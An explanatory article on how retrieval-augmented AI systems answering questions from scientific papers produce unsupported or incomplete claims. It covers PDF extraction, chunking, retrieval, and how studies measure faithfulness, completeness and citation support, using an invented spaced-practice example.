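# Hallucination and Unsupported Claims in AI Systems That Answer Questions from Scientific Papers for Teaching and Study

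## How does an AI system answer questions from papers, and what is an unsupported claim?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method for answering questions from a collection of documents. The system first finds passages relevant to the question. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, then writes an answer from those passages. If the collection consists of scientific papers, a student can ask a question in plain words and get a short answer that cites the papers it is based on. RAG makes invented content less common, but an answer can still contradict the paper it cites, add a claim the paper never makes, or leave out the most important result.

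Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced retrieval-augmented generation under that name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). A language model holds a lot of information from its training in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Lewis's group combined this "parametric memory" with a separate store of text that the model could draw on. The combined system wrote more factual and more specific answers than BART, a language model without such a store, and replacing the text in the store updated what the system could answer.

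A lecturer can load a reading list into such a system for a class to question, and a student can load the PDFs for next week's seminar. In a December 2025 poll of 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates, reported in *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026), about 49% had used AI to summarise an article while preparing assessed work, and 38% had used it that academic year to summarise, take notes from or quiz textbooks. The most common reasons for using AI in their studies were to improve their work, save time and get instant support. These figures cover all kinds of AI tools, but products built around a user's own documents are now easy to find. In April 2026 Google (2026) let university students aged 18 or over create personal class notebooks in its NotebookLM tool, each with up to 50 sources. Google renamed the tool Gemini Notebook in July, when *NotebookLM is now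 Gemini Notebook* (Woodward, 2026) put its users at more than 30 million. *NotebookLM as a Socratic physics tutor* (2025) describes how a teacher can upload a whole textbook with its solutions, generate more exercises from it and share the notebook with a class.

Universities also build their own question-answering systems. *Reducing Barriers to Academic Support* (2026) cites a survey that found 47 studies of RAG chatbots in education. For a master's thesis at the University of Bologna, *Building and Evaluating a Document-Grounded QA System*, De Faveri built a system that answers questions from papers by a university's faculty. A general-purpose model may not have been trained on those papers, and in academic work a claim is acceptable only if a reader can trace it to a source.

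### From PDF to answer

In an invented example, a psychology paper reports that spaced practice (several short study sessions instead of one long one) raised 48 undergraduates' test scores by 6 points after one week but produced no gain after a month. A student uploads this paper and some others, then asks whether spaced practice helps and whether the benefit lasts.

The system first extracts the text from each PDF. Papers often have two columns, and extraction software may merge them or lose the layout of an equation. For *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) tested a question-answering system with scientists at NASA and corrected the extracted text by hand to keep these errors out of their results. A product in everyday use has to work without such corrections. De Faveri's system extracts the text page by page, so that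 each piece keeps its page number for later citation.

Next the system cuts the text into passages, also called chunks, which are the units it will store and retrieve. Their size varies widely. Martin-Boyle and colleagues stored single sentences. Dayarathne, Ranaweera and Ganegoda (2025), in *Comparing the Performance of LLMs in RAG-based Question-Answering*, used 4,929 abstracts of computer science papers and allowed up to 1,024 characters per passage. They cut at paragraph breaks or the ends of sentences and let neighbouring passages share up to 200 characters. OpenAI's current guide for developers gives a default of 800 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), or roughly 600 English words, with 400 tokens shared between neighbours. At that setting, a paper of 8,000 tokens becomes 19 passages, and most of its words appear in two of them. The overlap makes a cut less likely to separate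 a result from the condition under which it holds.

An embedding model then converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Some embedding models are general, while others are specialised. For example, Dayarathne and colleagues used SPECTER, which was trained on scientific documents. The system does this once, in advance, and keeps the embeddings in an index with details such as the title and page.

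When a question arrives, the same model converts it into an embedding too, and the system compares it with those of the passages. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

$$\text{similarity}(q,p)=\frac{q\cdot p}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert p\rVert}=\frac{\sum_i q_i p_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2}}$$

Here $q$ is the embedding of the question and $p$ that of a passage. The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The bottom divides by the lengths of the two lists, seen as arrows in space, so that only their directions count. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 means no relation and −1 means opposite directions. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the student's question is (3, 4), the passage with the one-week result is (4, 3), and a passage about ethics approval is (4, −3). The first passage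 scores (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. The second scores (12 − 12) / (5 × 5) = 0 and ranks last.

Ranking by embeddings is called dense retrieval. The older alternative, keyword retrieval, ranks passages by the words they share with the question. Its standard formula, BM25, gives rare words more weight. OpenAI illustrates the difference with the question "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence dating the first lunar landing to July 1969 shares no words with the question, so it scores 0% on a simple measure of word overlap, but it scores 65% on cosine similarity. A sentence about eating moon cake scores 40% on word overlap and 28% on cosine similarity. Developers can also combine the two rankings.

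The system keeps only the highest-ranked passages. De Faveri kept five. OpenAI's service returns at most ten unless the developer asks for more. Dayarathne's group also took up to ten, but rejected any passage with a similarity below 0.6. The system in the NASA study searched in rounds. It found the 12 closest sentences, added key phrases from them to the question, and searched again until it had 60 sentences. Adding these phrases helps when a researcher asks about "noise" but the paper uses the term "acoustic emissions".

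Some products skip the search when the collection is small. According to Anthropic's *Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) for Projects*, the company's assistant, Claude, loads all of a project's files while they fit in its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Claude switches to retrieval as the files approach that limit.

The system then combines the chosen passages, the question and some instructions into a single text called the prompt. Dayarathne and colleagues instructed the model to use only the retrieved text, make no assumptions and indicate when it could not answer. Martin-Boyle and colleagues labelled every sentence with its paper, section and identification number, and asked for a traceable citation for each claim.

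The model generates the answer from the prompt, token by token. The passages strongly influence what it writes, but so does its training, and nothing in this basic process checks the finished sentences against the passages. The model can therefore fail to follow the instruction to use only the sources. Google's *Understand anything with Gemini Notebook* (2026) advertises an assistant "grounded only in the information you provide". The basic design can limit which documents the system searches, but it cannot guarantee that those documents support every sentence of the answer. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026), which describes a campus tutor named CourseChat, more carefully states that the course collection gives control over the evidence that reaches the model but does not make the answer correct. An answer can include a working link to a textbook passage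 and still misinterpret that passage.

The language models in these university studies are old or small by the standards of late 2026. Martin-Boyle's group used Mixtral-8x7B, and Dayarathne's compared GPT-3.5 with four small open models. But OpenAI's current guide still describes the same steps of splitting, embedding, searching and pasting, with GPT-6 Astra writing the answer.

### Supported, contradicted, or not in the paper

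Suppose the student with the question about spaced practice receives an answer that makes four claims.

| Claim in the invented answer | What the invented paper reports | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 48 students took part | 48 undergraduates | Supported |
| They gained 6 points after a week | A gain of 6 points at one week | Supported |
| The gain lasted | No gain after a month | Contradicted |
| Sleep explains the gain | Nothing about sleep | Not in the paper |

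The answer also omits the null result at one month, which is half of what the student asked about.

An unsupported claim is a statement in an answer that the source papers do not establish, whether or not it is true. The third and fourth claims are both unsupported. The source paper contradicts the claim that the gain lasted, and it neither supports nor contradicts the claim about sleep. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) expresses this difference in logical notation, where $R$ is the reference text and $c$ is a claim. The expression $R \models c$ means that the text gives sufficient evidence for the claim, and $R \models \neg c$ means that the text contradicts it. Missing support, $R \not\models c$, is a weaker condition than contradiction.

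Valjakka and colleagues use this notation to define two ways an answer can fail. It fails on faithfulness if it contains at least one claim $c$ with $R \not\models c$. It fails on factual correctness only if some claim contradicts the reference, or if some specific, checkable claim is false. Their $R$ was a set of short reference answers to general-knowledge questions, but the definitions also apply when $R$ is a set of passages from papers. They note that faithfulness is often the goal in RAG.

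The claim about sleep could be true and still unsupported. Other research might show that sleep between sessions does explain the gain, but a student who cited this paper for the claim would credit the researchers with a finding they never reported. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) built an early framework for judging support, called Attributable to Identified Sources. Its human raters judge whether the identified source supports a statement, not whether the statement is true.

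Conversely, a claim can match the paper and still be false, because papers can be wrong. If the 6 points came from a mistake in the data and the real gain was 2, the answer's second claim would be false, and checking it against the paper would not expose the mistake.

An answer is correct if it is true, though many studies measure correctness by whether the answer agrees with an expert's reference answer. It is faithful if the passages given to the model support its claims, and complete if it contains the facts that the question needs. An answer can be correct and faithful but still incomplete. For example, one expert in the NASA study asked how engineers had tested a microphone array before putting it into service. The answer described the testing and noted that 8 of 185 microphones had needed replacement. The expert called it "accurate but incomplete" because it left out the main test,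 which had produced most of the lessons for improving the array.

Faithfulness is judged against the passages, which are usually only part of a paper. The retriever, the part of the system that selects them, might have found the one-week result and missed the one-month result. An answer that reported only the 6-point gain would then be faithful to the passages but badly incomplete. If the answer also claimed that the gain lasted, the passages would not support that claim, but a reader would need the full paper to see that it is false.

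Sometimes the papers do not contain an answer. If the student asks whether spaced practice works for ten-year-olds, this paper cannot help, and the system should abstain, which means declining to answer, for example by stating that the papers do not contain the information. A system that answers anyway is usually answering from memory, meaning what the model learned in training. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026), whose writers work for a company that sells a RAG product, calls any answer without support in the documents a "grounding violation", even if the answer is right, and reserves "factual hallucination" for wrong answers. The model's memory is often right on well-known subjects, so a test that checks only correctness does not reveal that the system answered without using the documents. On obscure subjects, a system that answers from memory makes up answers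 and states them confidently.

### What researchers mean by hallucination

In general, a hallucination is plausible generated content that is false or has no basis in the sources, but definitions vary. *HalluScore* (2026) limits the term to the generation of an unsupported real-world fact, which excludes many other errors. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Techniques for Mitigating Hallucinated Information in RAG Systems*, use a broader definition that includes responses that are incorrect, unsupported by the retrieved references or misaligned with the question. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) counts even a true answer as a hallucination if it leaves part of the question unanswered. Its example gives the date Joe Biden became president but omits the opponent he defeated, which the question also asked for. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*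 (2025) takes the number of overlapping schemes as a sign that the field is still working out its categories.

The answer about spaced practice contains one, two or three hallucinations, depending on which definition a study uses. The factual-correctness test of Valjakka's group counts the claim that the gain lasted, and counts the claim about sleep only if it is false. Their faithfulness test counts both. *HAD* (2025) classifies hallucinations into 11 categories, with separate ones for contradicting the input, for "baseless information" and for omitting details when the task calls for a complete account, so the missing one-month result counts as well.

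## At which steps do wrong and incomplete answers arise?

Suppose the invented paper on spaced practice has a table of results, and the one-month result appears only there.

| Time of test | Mean score, spaced practice | Mean score, one long session | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one week | 74 | 68 | 6 |
| After one month | 61 | 61 | 0 |

The student asks, as before, whether spaced practice helps and whether the benefit lasts. The answer needs both rows. If text extraction drops the second row, the later steps cannot restore it, and the student may get half an answer, a statement that the information is missing, or a false claim.

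### Text extraction

A PDF file records the position of each character on the page but often does not record which characters belong to the same column, table row or equation, so extraction software has to infer this from the layout.

Software that reads straight across a two-column page joins unrelated text from the two columns. The nonsense term "vegetative electron microscopy" probably arose this way. According to Retraction Watch (2025), a news site that covers errors and fraud in research, a 1959 article has the word "vegetative" in its left column directly opposite "electron microscopy" in its right. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, gave language models snippets of the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense term, and the error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Some papers may instead contain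 the term because of a translation error, since the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. The language models learned the term in training, but a RAG system could repeat such an error more directly if it stored the joined line from a badly extracted page as a passage and cited the page.

Extraction can drop rows and labels from tables or change digits. For *REANIMATOR* (2025), researchers checked 456 extracted tables by hand. About 63% were perfect and about 5% had serious damage, such as missing or merged columns. The researchers classed missing rows as "noticeable but minor imperfections", but in the spaced-practice table one missing row would remove half of the findings. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) reports a similar real case. An extraction program left out the label "Social" and its 25% weight from a set of environmental, social and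 governance scores, but kept the neighbouring labels and all three scores. Another program changed a total of 426,370 dollars to 420,370.

Common quality measures barely register a single critical error, such as a changed number, because they average over the whole page. Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed *ParseBench-2* so that one such error should lower the score of an otherwise correct page by at least 10 points out of 100. They work for LlamaIndex, a company that sells extraction software. The best of the 44 configurations they tried scored 90.1 in November 2026.

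Scientific papers are harder for programs to read than most documents. *Ryze* (2026), which describes a tool for biomedical papers, reports that general-purpose programs frequently misread gene names, chemical formulae and chart labels. *Exploring LLMs for Scientific Information Extraction Using The SciEx Framework* (2025) traces other errors to merged table cells, nested headers and old scans in which the scale of a graph is unreadable. The question-answering system in *PageRecall* (2026) usually found the right rows of a table but got only about 24% of the cell values right. The main causes of error were misread numbers in dense tables and cells whose value depends on several levels of header.

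In *OCR Hinders RAG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how much this damage affects the answers. They collected 8,561 pages from seven kinds of document, including academic papers and textbooks, and used GPT-4o to write questions about them. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B, answered from text that experts had corrected and from the raw output of several extraction programs. The answers were scored by F1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. The models scored 36.1 out of 100 with the corrected text and 31.1 with the best program's output, a loss of 14%. On questions about charts, the score fell from 32.9 to about 10 with MinerU and Marker, which could not read charts. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the best program overall, the score fell from 18.7 to 8.8 on questions that required joining paragraphs in the right order.

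Newer programs still lose this kind of structure. *When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (Sun, wangdexian and colleagues, 2026) tested ten of them on difficult industrial documents. Answers about multi-column pages were 32 percentage points less accurate with the output of PaddleOCR-VL, the program with the best average, than with perfect text. For tables that run across two pages, the loss was 22 points. The share of the needed evidence that the system retrieved fell by only 11 points for these tables, so some of the evidence must have reached the model in a form it could not use. When GPT-5 was given pictures of the retrieved pages instead of the extracted text, average accuracy fell from 74% to 53%.

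In the invented paper, the table begins at the bottom of one page and its last row falls on the next. The software keeps the caption, "Mean scores after one week and after one month", and the one-week row, but loses the one-month row.

### Cutting the text into passages

Even if extraction preserves the whole table, splitting it between the two rows would leave the one-month row in a separate passage without column headings. That passage would contain little more than "61, 61, 0", and nobody could tell what the numbers measure.

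*KnowRAG* (Moutaoukkil, El Mezouary and Boumalek, 2026) describes a similar case in a system that answered questions about ten papers on RAG. When asked which method had the highest results on one dataset, the system retrieved the right table, but the passage began with a run of bare numbers. GPT-3.5-turbo, which wrote the answers, named R²AG instead of the correct answer, R²AG+RAFT.

Cutting papers into passages can damage ordinary prose too. If a paper states a result in one paragraph and limits it to undergraduates in the next, a cut between them leaves a passage in which the result seems to apply to everyone. Moutaoukkil's group cut its papers into passages of 1,000 tokens with an overlap of only 30, and found that the cuts had separated key ideas from their sources. *Chunk Twice, Embed Once* (2025), a study of chemistry papers, treats overlap as a partial remedy. Even with overlap, a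 condition may be too far from the result it limits for both to fit in the same passage.

Systems also easily miss details that appear in only one small part of a document. Kreileder, Reisinger and Fischer (2026), in *Evaluating Chunking Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Academic Texts*, asked a small system for the authors, titles and supervisors of 13 theses. The median retrieval score was zero for all three ways of splitting the text, partly because rows of dots from contents pages had ended up in the index. Some answers still received good ratings, and Kreileder and colleagues suspect that the model relied on what it had learned in training about how theses usually look. This explanation is unconfirmed because their automatic check of faithfulness failed in 44% of cases.

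### Retrieval

Retrieval can miss a relevant passage if its wording differs from the question's. The student asks whether the benefit "lasts", while a paper might report that the groups "did not differ at day 30". Embeddings should match text despite such differences, but a passage can closely resemble a question without answering it. When Moutaoukkil and colleagues asked their system how the training of two other systems, REALM and DPR, differed, it retrieved a passage about the architecture of a third, BERT. REALM, DPR and BERT all involve "encoders" and "pre-training", so the passage was very similar to the question.

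Questions that identify a paper only by description cause similar trouble. In development tests, the system in *PageRecall* missed 38 relevant papers and wrongly selected 9, and the hardest cases were descriptions without a distinctive acronym. Follow-up questions are harder still, because much of their meaning depends on the earlier conversation. In *KnowRAG*, one question, after a discussion of the components of RAG, was "What are the three main ones?" The system retrieved a passage about datasets and listed three datasets.

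A basic system retrieves passages only once, before the model begins to write. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that search repeatedly, points out that the model in a basic system cannot pause to request missing information. One passage may show that a second fact is needed, but the passage containing that fact may look nothing like the original question, so the single search may miss it.

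For the question about spaced practice, the damaged table ranks high because its caption mentions one month. The paper's introduction also ranks high because it cites earlier studies that found lasting benefits from spacing. Both passages are on topic, but neither shows what happened after a month in this experiment.

### Passages that do not contain the answer

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, distinguished passages that are merely relevant to a question from passages that are sufficient to answer it. Context is sufficient if and only if the information in it makes some answer to the question plausible. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding a sentence about Ali's train journey from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. The definition does not require the passages to be true,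 so a researcher can apply it without knowing the correct answer.

Joren's group used Gemini 1.5 Pro to sort questions by this definition, after it had matched human labels in 93% of 115 trial cases. The questions came from three general-knowledge collections, not from research papers. In Musique, whose questions require several linked facts, 55.4% of the questions came with insufficient context.

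Retrieval made three models, all since replaced, abstain less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions without passages but only 52% with them. For Gemini 1.5 Pro the share fell from 100% to 18.6%, and for GPT-4o from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this drop is desirable, because good passages make more questions answerable. But the models also gave many wrong answers when the passages did not contain enough information, and Joren and colleagues suggest that having any passages at all may make a model more confident.

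Leading models answered correctly in 35–62% of cases where the passages they were given did not contain enough information to answer the question. Some of these answers came from training, some were correct guesses on yes-or-no questions, and in others a passage filled one gap in what the model had learned in training. A student reading such an answer cannot tell whether it came from the papers.

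In the running example, the model receives a gain of 6 points, a sentence about lasting benefits in earlier studies, and a caption that mentions one month. From these it can write, "Spaced practice raised scores by 6 points, and the benefit lasted for a month", and cite the table. The claim is false, although each part resembles something in the passages. A student who opened the PDF at the cited table and read on to the next page would find the row that refutes it.

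A model can also combine passages from different papers. One question in *KnowRAG* listed some researchers and asked for the title of their paper, which was about machine translation. The system answered with the title of another paper, on RAG. It had retrieved part of a reference list, where the names and titles of many works appear close together.

Some questions contain a false premise. If the student asks why the benefit of spaced practice lasted for a month, a model that accepts the premise will explain an effect that the paper did not find. Retrieval can make this error more likely, because a passage about lasting benefits resembles the question more than a table entry of zero does. Joren's group left out the false-premise questions in one of its collections, so its error rates do not cover this case.

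### Tracing errors facet by facet

Even with sufficient context, the models in Joren's study usually gave wrong answers more often than they abstained. In *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG*, Elchafei, Swain and colleagues (2026) tried to separate errors caused by missing evidence from errors in how the model uses evidence. They split each question into facets, smaller questions that each ask for one fact. They used 3,000 questions (24,039 facets) from HotpotQA, a collection of questions about Wikipedia articles, and 1,500 questions (11,007 facets) from a medical collection based on clinical guidelines and reference texts. Neither collection contains questions about research papers.

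The system retrieved five passages for each facet. Then GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each answered it in three ways. A strict prompt told the model to use only the passages and to reply "NO_ANSWER" if they did not clearly support an answer. A soft prompt also allowed general knowledge. In the third condition the model had no passages. A separate language model then compared each answer $a$ with each passage $c$ and estimated the probability that the passage implied or contradicted it:

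$$\text{faith}(a,c)=P(\text{entail})-P(\text{contradict})$$

A score near 1 means the passage supports the answer, and a score near −1 means the passage contradicts it. Elchafei and colleagues gave each facet its highest score across the passages. They sorted each facet into one of five categories using these scores, the similarity of the passages to the facet, and the pattern of success across the three conditions.

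| Category | How a facet qualifies | Medical | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence failure | Retrieval finds nothing relevant, and the strict prompt gives no answer | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| Evidence misalignment | The passages are on topic but contradict the answer or fail to support it | 7.5% | 0.7% |
| Evidence overridden | Retrieval finds relevant passages, but the strict prompt fails while the soft prompt or no retrieval succeeds | 28.4% | 42.3% |
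| Evidence helpful | The model fails without passages and succeeds with the strict prompt | 38.1% | 37.6% |
| Evidence robust | All three conditions give correct, consistent answers | 19.0% | 13.6% |

In the medical data, models overrode the evidence about four times as often as the evidence was missing, and in HotpotQA seven times as often. Elchafei's group concludes that hallucination in RAG comes mainly from models ignoring good evidence and answering from memory. The group attributes the higher HotpotQA figure to how much general knowledge models absorb in training.

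The categories do not separate the causes cleanly enough to support that conclusion. In one worked example, the question is which Oklahoma player in the 1951 Sugar Bowl later won the Heisman Trophy, an American football award. With the strict prompt, the model answered "NO_ANSWER" for both facets, while with the soft prompt it correctly answered Billy Vessels. The study classifies both facets as overridden because the passages were very similar to the questions (0.82 and 0.77). But the support scores were only 0.00 and 0.10, and the study itself describes the evidence for one facet as insufficient. The passages may not have contained the answer. If so, abstaining was correct under the strict prompt, and the model had no good evidence to override.

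The results for individual models raise the same doubt. All three models worked with the same facets and the same retriever, so evidence should have been missing about equally often for each. In the medical data, however, the share of evidence failure was 0.2% for GPT-4o mini and 20.6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the label must depend partly on how the model responds. The 28.4% and 42.3% are best read as the share of facets where the model received similar-looking passages but did not answer correctly under the strict prompt. An unknown portion of these facets belongs under insufficient context.

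Passages can also lead a model to answer incorrectly when it would have answered correctly from memory. One HotpotQA question asks for the national descent of an Ottoman Grand Vizier. GPT-4o mini correctly answered "Serb" without passages, but answered "Bosnian" when given passages and the soft prompt.

Strict instructions to use only the evidence sometimes lowered a model's scores below those it got with no passages. On complex medical questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash had an F1 score of 0.176 with the strict prompt, 0.340 without retrieval and 0.357 with the soft prompt. In the medical data, the strict prompt scored lower than no retrieval for every model and type of question, though once by only 0.001. But on HotpotQA questions that require linking two articles, the strict prompt scored higher than no retrieval with all three models. According to the study's summary, strict prompting fell below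 no retrieval in 30% of cases, but elsewhere the study gives roughly the same figure for questions that got worse under the soft prompt, so the averages are better evidence.

The scoring method explains at least part of this penalty. "NO_ANSWER" shares no words with the reference answer, so it scores zero even if the passages lack the information, while a guess from memory can score well. Abstention may be more useful than a guess to a student who wants to know what a particular set of papers reports.

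Moutaoukkil and colleagues reached nearly the opposite diagnosis, attributing 46% of errors to content missing from the stored passages, 23% to retrieval and only 4% to the model. These numbers add up to about 74%, and they cannot be shares of the errors, because the figure for missing content in each of the four question sets is the percentage of questions whose answers were not in the stored passages. That figure was 82% in the worst set, yet GPT-4, the automatic judge, marked GPT-3.5-turbo correct on half of the questions, so either GPT-3.5-turbo often answered from memory or GPT-4 made mistakes.

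Still, coverage in that set was low because the source papers relied heavily on tables, which the system had failed to store. HotpotQA supplies plain text from Wikipedia, so a test on it cannot measure how many answers are lost when a system extracts text from a PDF.

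## How are errors counted, and how far can the counts be trusted?

Some studies mark each answer as a whole, right or wrong. Accuracy is then the share of all questions that a system answers correctly, and precision is the share of correct answers among the questions it does not decline:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{\text{correct answers}}{\text{all questions}}\qquad\text{precision}=\frac{\text{correct answers}}{\text{questions not declined}}$$

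A system that gets 80 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 10 has an accuracy of 80% and a precision of 80/90, or 89%. Accuracy counts a declined question the same as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise accuracy but never lower it. Precision ignores declined questions, so a system could answer one easy question correctly, decline the other 99 and score 100%.

Long answers are often partly right, so other studies count the claims and facts inside them:

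$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{\text{supported claims}}{\text{all claims in the answer}}\qquad\text{completeness}=\frac{\text{needed facts present}}{\text{all needed facts}}$$

The invented answer about spaced practice claimed that 48 students took part, that they gained 6 points after a week, that the gain lasted and that sleep explains it. The paper supports the first two claims, so faithfulness is 2/4. Suppose a lecturer decides a good answer needs three facts: the 48 undergraduates, the 6-point gain after a week and the lack of any gain after a month. The answer contains only the first two, so completeness is 2/3.

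| Invented answer | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| The original four claims | 2/4 = 50% | 2/3 = 67% |
| Only the 6-point gain after a week | 1/1 = 100% | 1/3 = 33% |
| All three needed facts, plus three claims about sleep | 3/6 = 50% | 3/3 = 100% |

Completeness depends on the lecturer's list. Without the number of participants on it, the original answer would drop from 67% to 50%.

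Citations need their own measures. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, examined ScholarQA-CS2, a test of long, cited answers to computer science questions from real users. It uses two:

$$\text{citation precision}=\frac{\text{citations that support their claim}}{\text{all citations}}\qquad\text{citation recall}=\frac{\text{claims their citations fully support}}{\text{all claims}}$$

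Partial support is enough for citation precision but not for citation recall. If the spaced-practice answer cites the paper only after its first two claims, its citation precision is 100% and its citation recall is 50%. A student who looks up both citations will find nothing wrong, because the false claim has no citation. If the answer cites the paper after all four claims, precision falls to 50% and recall stays at 50%.

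### How automatic checkers work

Checking claims by hand is slow. Li, Palfi and colleagues (2025) report in *Overview of the SciHal25 Shared Task on Hallucination Detection for Scientific Content* that experts needed an average of seven minutes per claim. Most studies therefore use a program that splits an answer into claims, compares each claim with the passages and adds up the results.

How an answer is split into claims affects its score. If a checker treats "they gained 6 points after a week and the gain lasted" as one claim, the spaced-practice answer has three claims, only one of which is supported, and its faithfulness falls from 50% to 33%.

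For the comparison, some checkers use an entailment classifier, a small model trained to estimate the probability that one text supports another. Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, combines these probabilities into a risk score for the whole answer:

$$S=1-\min_j\,\max_d\,P(d\text{ supports }r_j)$$

For each sentence $r_j$ of the answer, the formula uses the passage $d$ that supports it best, because one good passage is enough. The score is 1 minus the probability for the least-supported sentence. If the four sentences about spaced practice had best probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.04 and 0.10, the score would be 1 − 0.04 = 0.96. The developer chooses the score above which the checker flags an answer.

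Other checkers use a general-purpose language model as a judge. In ScholarQA-CS2, Gemini 2.5 Flash lists the claims in each section of an answer and judges whether excerpts from the cited papers support them. If a system supplies only a paper's title, the judge can award half credit, although nobody can confirm a specific result from a title.

A model, Claude Opus 4, also prepared the lists of needed facts for ScholarQA-CS2 by collecting candidate points from a pool of reports and merging them. Experts preferred these lists in 70% of the comparisons that included them, and preferred lists written by people in 28% of theirs. But a fact that every report in the pool missed is unlikely to be on the list, so leaving it out of an answer would not lower any system's completeness score.

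### Similarity is a poor test of truth

An older and cheaper method compares an answer with a reference answer written by an expert. ROUGE-L, a common measure of this kind, finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. If the reference answer is "The gain did not last a month", the false answer "The gain did last a month" shares six words with it and scores 0.92 out of 1. The true answer "Scores were equal at day 30" shares none and scores 0.

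For *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), three people marked 200 answers that Mistral-7B had given to general-knowledge questions. The agreement score with the human labels was 0.72 for GPT-4o mini, acting as a judge, and 0.14 for ROUGE. The sample deliberately included cases where the two methods conflicted, so a random sample would probably show a smaller gap. Researchers commonly count an answer as hallucinated if its ROUGE score is below 0.3. Answers of more than 100 tokens, as explanations for students can easily be, consistently scored below 0.3 whether or not they were true.

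Different wordings of the same fact have similar embeddings, but so do "the gain lasted" and "the gain did not last". BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of individual words, matched the judge's labels less well than ROUGE did. Given one correct and one incorrect answer by Llama-3.1-8B, BERTScore ranked the correct one higher about 77% of the time, compared with 88% for ROUGE.

Checking answers against the source documents instead of a reference answer does not solve the problem. Sinha set detectors to catch about 95% of hallucinated answers and counted how many faithful answers they flagged by mistake. When the hallucinated answers were taken from other questions, the detectors flagged no faithful answers. On HaluEval, a collection of plausible errors written by ChatGPT, embedding similarity flagged every faithful answer, and a pair of stronger entailment classifiers flagged 57%. GPT-4o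 mini as a judge flagged 7%, but it caught only 67% of the errors. If set to catch 67% too, embedding similarity would still have flagged an estimated 78% of faithful answers.

### How well model judges agree with people

Studies often report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each rater assigned labels at random, using each label as often as they actually did. For *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), two people and DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged whether quotations supported 70 clinical claims fully, partly or not at all. The first person agreed with the model on 64 claims, or 91.4%. The agreement expected by chance was 39.6%, so kappa is (0.914 − 0.396) / (1 − 0.396) = 0.86. The second person agreed with the model on 88.6% of the claims, and the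 two people agreed with each other on 91.4%, so the model matched the people almost as well as they matched each other.

*Verified Misguidance* (2026), a study of citation failures in systems that search the web, reports similar kappa values. Agreement between GPT-4o mini and the majority of three people ranged from 0.79 to 0.88 across five kinds of judgement.

Agreement was much lower for claims in long research reports. Hwang and colleagues asked 15 researchers in AI and language technology to check 80 claims that Gemini 2.5 Flash had also judged. The researchers agreed with the model on whether a claim was fully supported in 69% of cases, and on individual citations in 75% of cases. In 85% of the disagreements about full support, the model accepted the claim and the researcher did not. Across the 80 claims, citation recall would be about 22 percentage points higher if calculated from the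 model's verdicts rather than the researchers'. Unclear writing caused some of the disagreement. Without the claims from Elicit, a research assistant whose reports often confused the researchers, agreement rose to 75% on full support and 81% on individual citations.

*Verifiable by Construction* found the opposite bias, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash judging more strictly than the person in all 14 disagreements. No standard correction therefore exists for model judges' scores, and each judge needs to be compared with people on the same kind of text.

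The evaluators' expertise also matters. When Hwang's group gave experts questions near their fields, the model and the experts agreed 63% of the time when comparing citation recall between reports. Agreement was 53% when experts wrote their own questions about topics they knew intimately. The samples were small, but specialists may apply a stricter standard to citations than a model judge does.

Experts also disagree with each other. Li's group at the publisher Elsevier asked experts to label claims as supported, contradicted or unverifiable from the abstracts of papers. For about half of the claims, the first expert's label differed from a model's. A second expert labelled these claims and agreed with the first on only 55%, a kappa of 0.30. A checker cannot reliably match labels on which experts disagree this often.

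The choice of checker can also change a result considerably. Alsayyed, Khelfa and Hawash tested one system on 80 questions that required linking several facts in *Reducing Hallucinations in Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Wikidata-Based Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Three checkers that used the same references rated 60%, 75% and 77.5% of the system's answers factual. A fourth, which tested whether the retrieved text supported the answers, accepted 68%. Without retrieval, the same language model scored between 32.5% and 38.75% on the first three checkers, so all three showed a large benefit from retrieval. Two systems scored by the same checker are easier to compare than two percentages from different studies.

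### Questions the collection cannot answer

Brehme, Ströhle and Breu (2025), in *Can LLMs Be Trusted for Evaluating RAG Systems?*, reviewed 63 papers and found 87 existing sets of test questions. The most widely used come from public text, so a model may answer them from memory.

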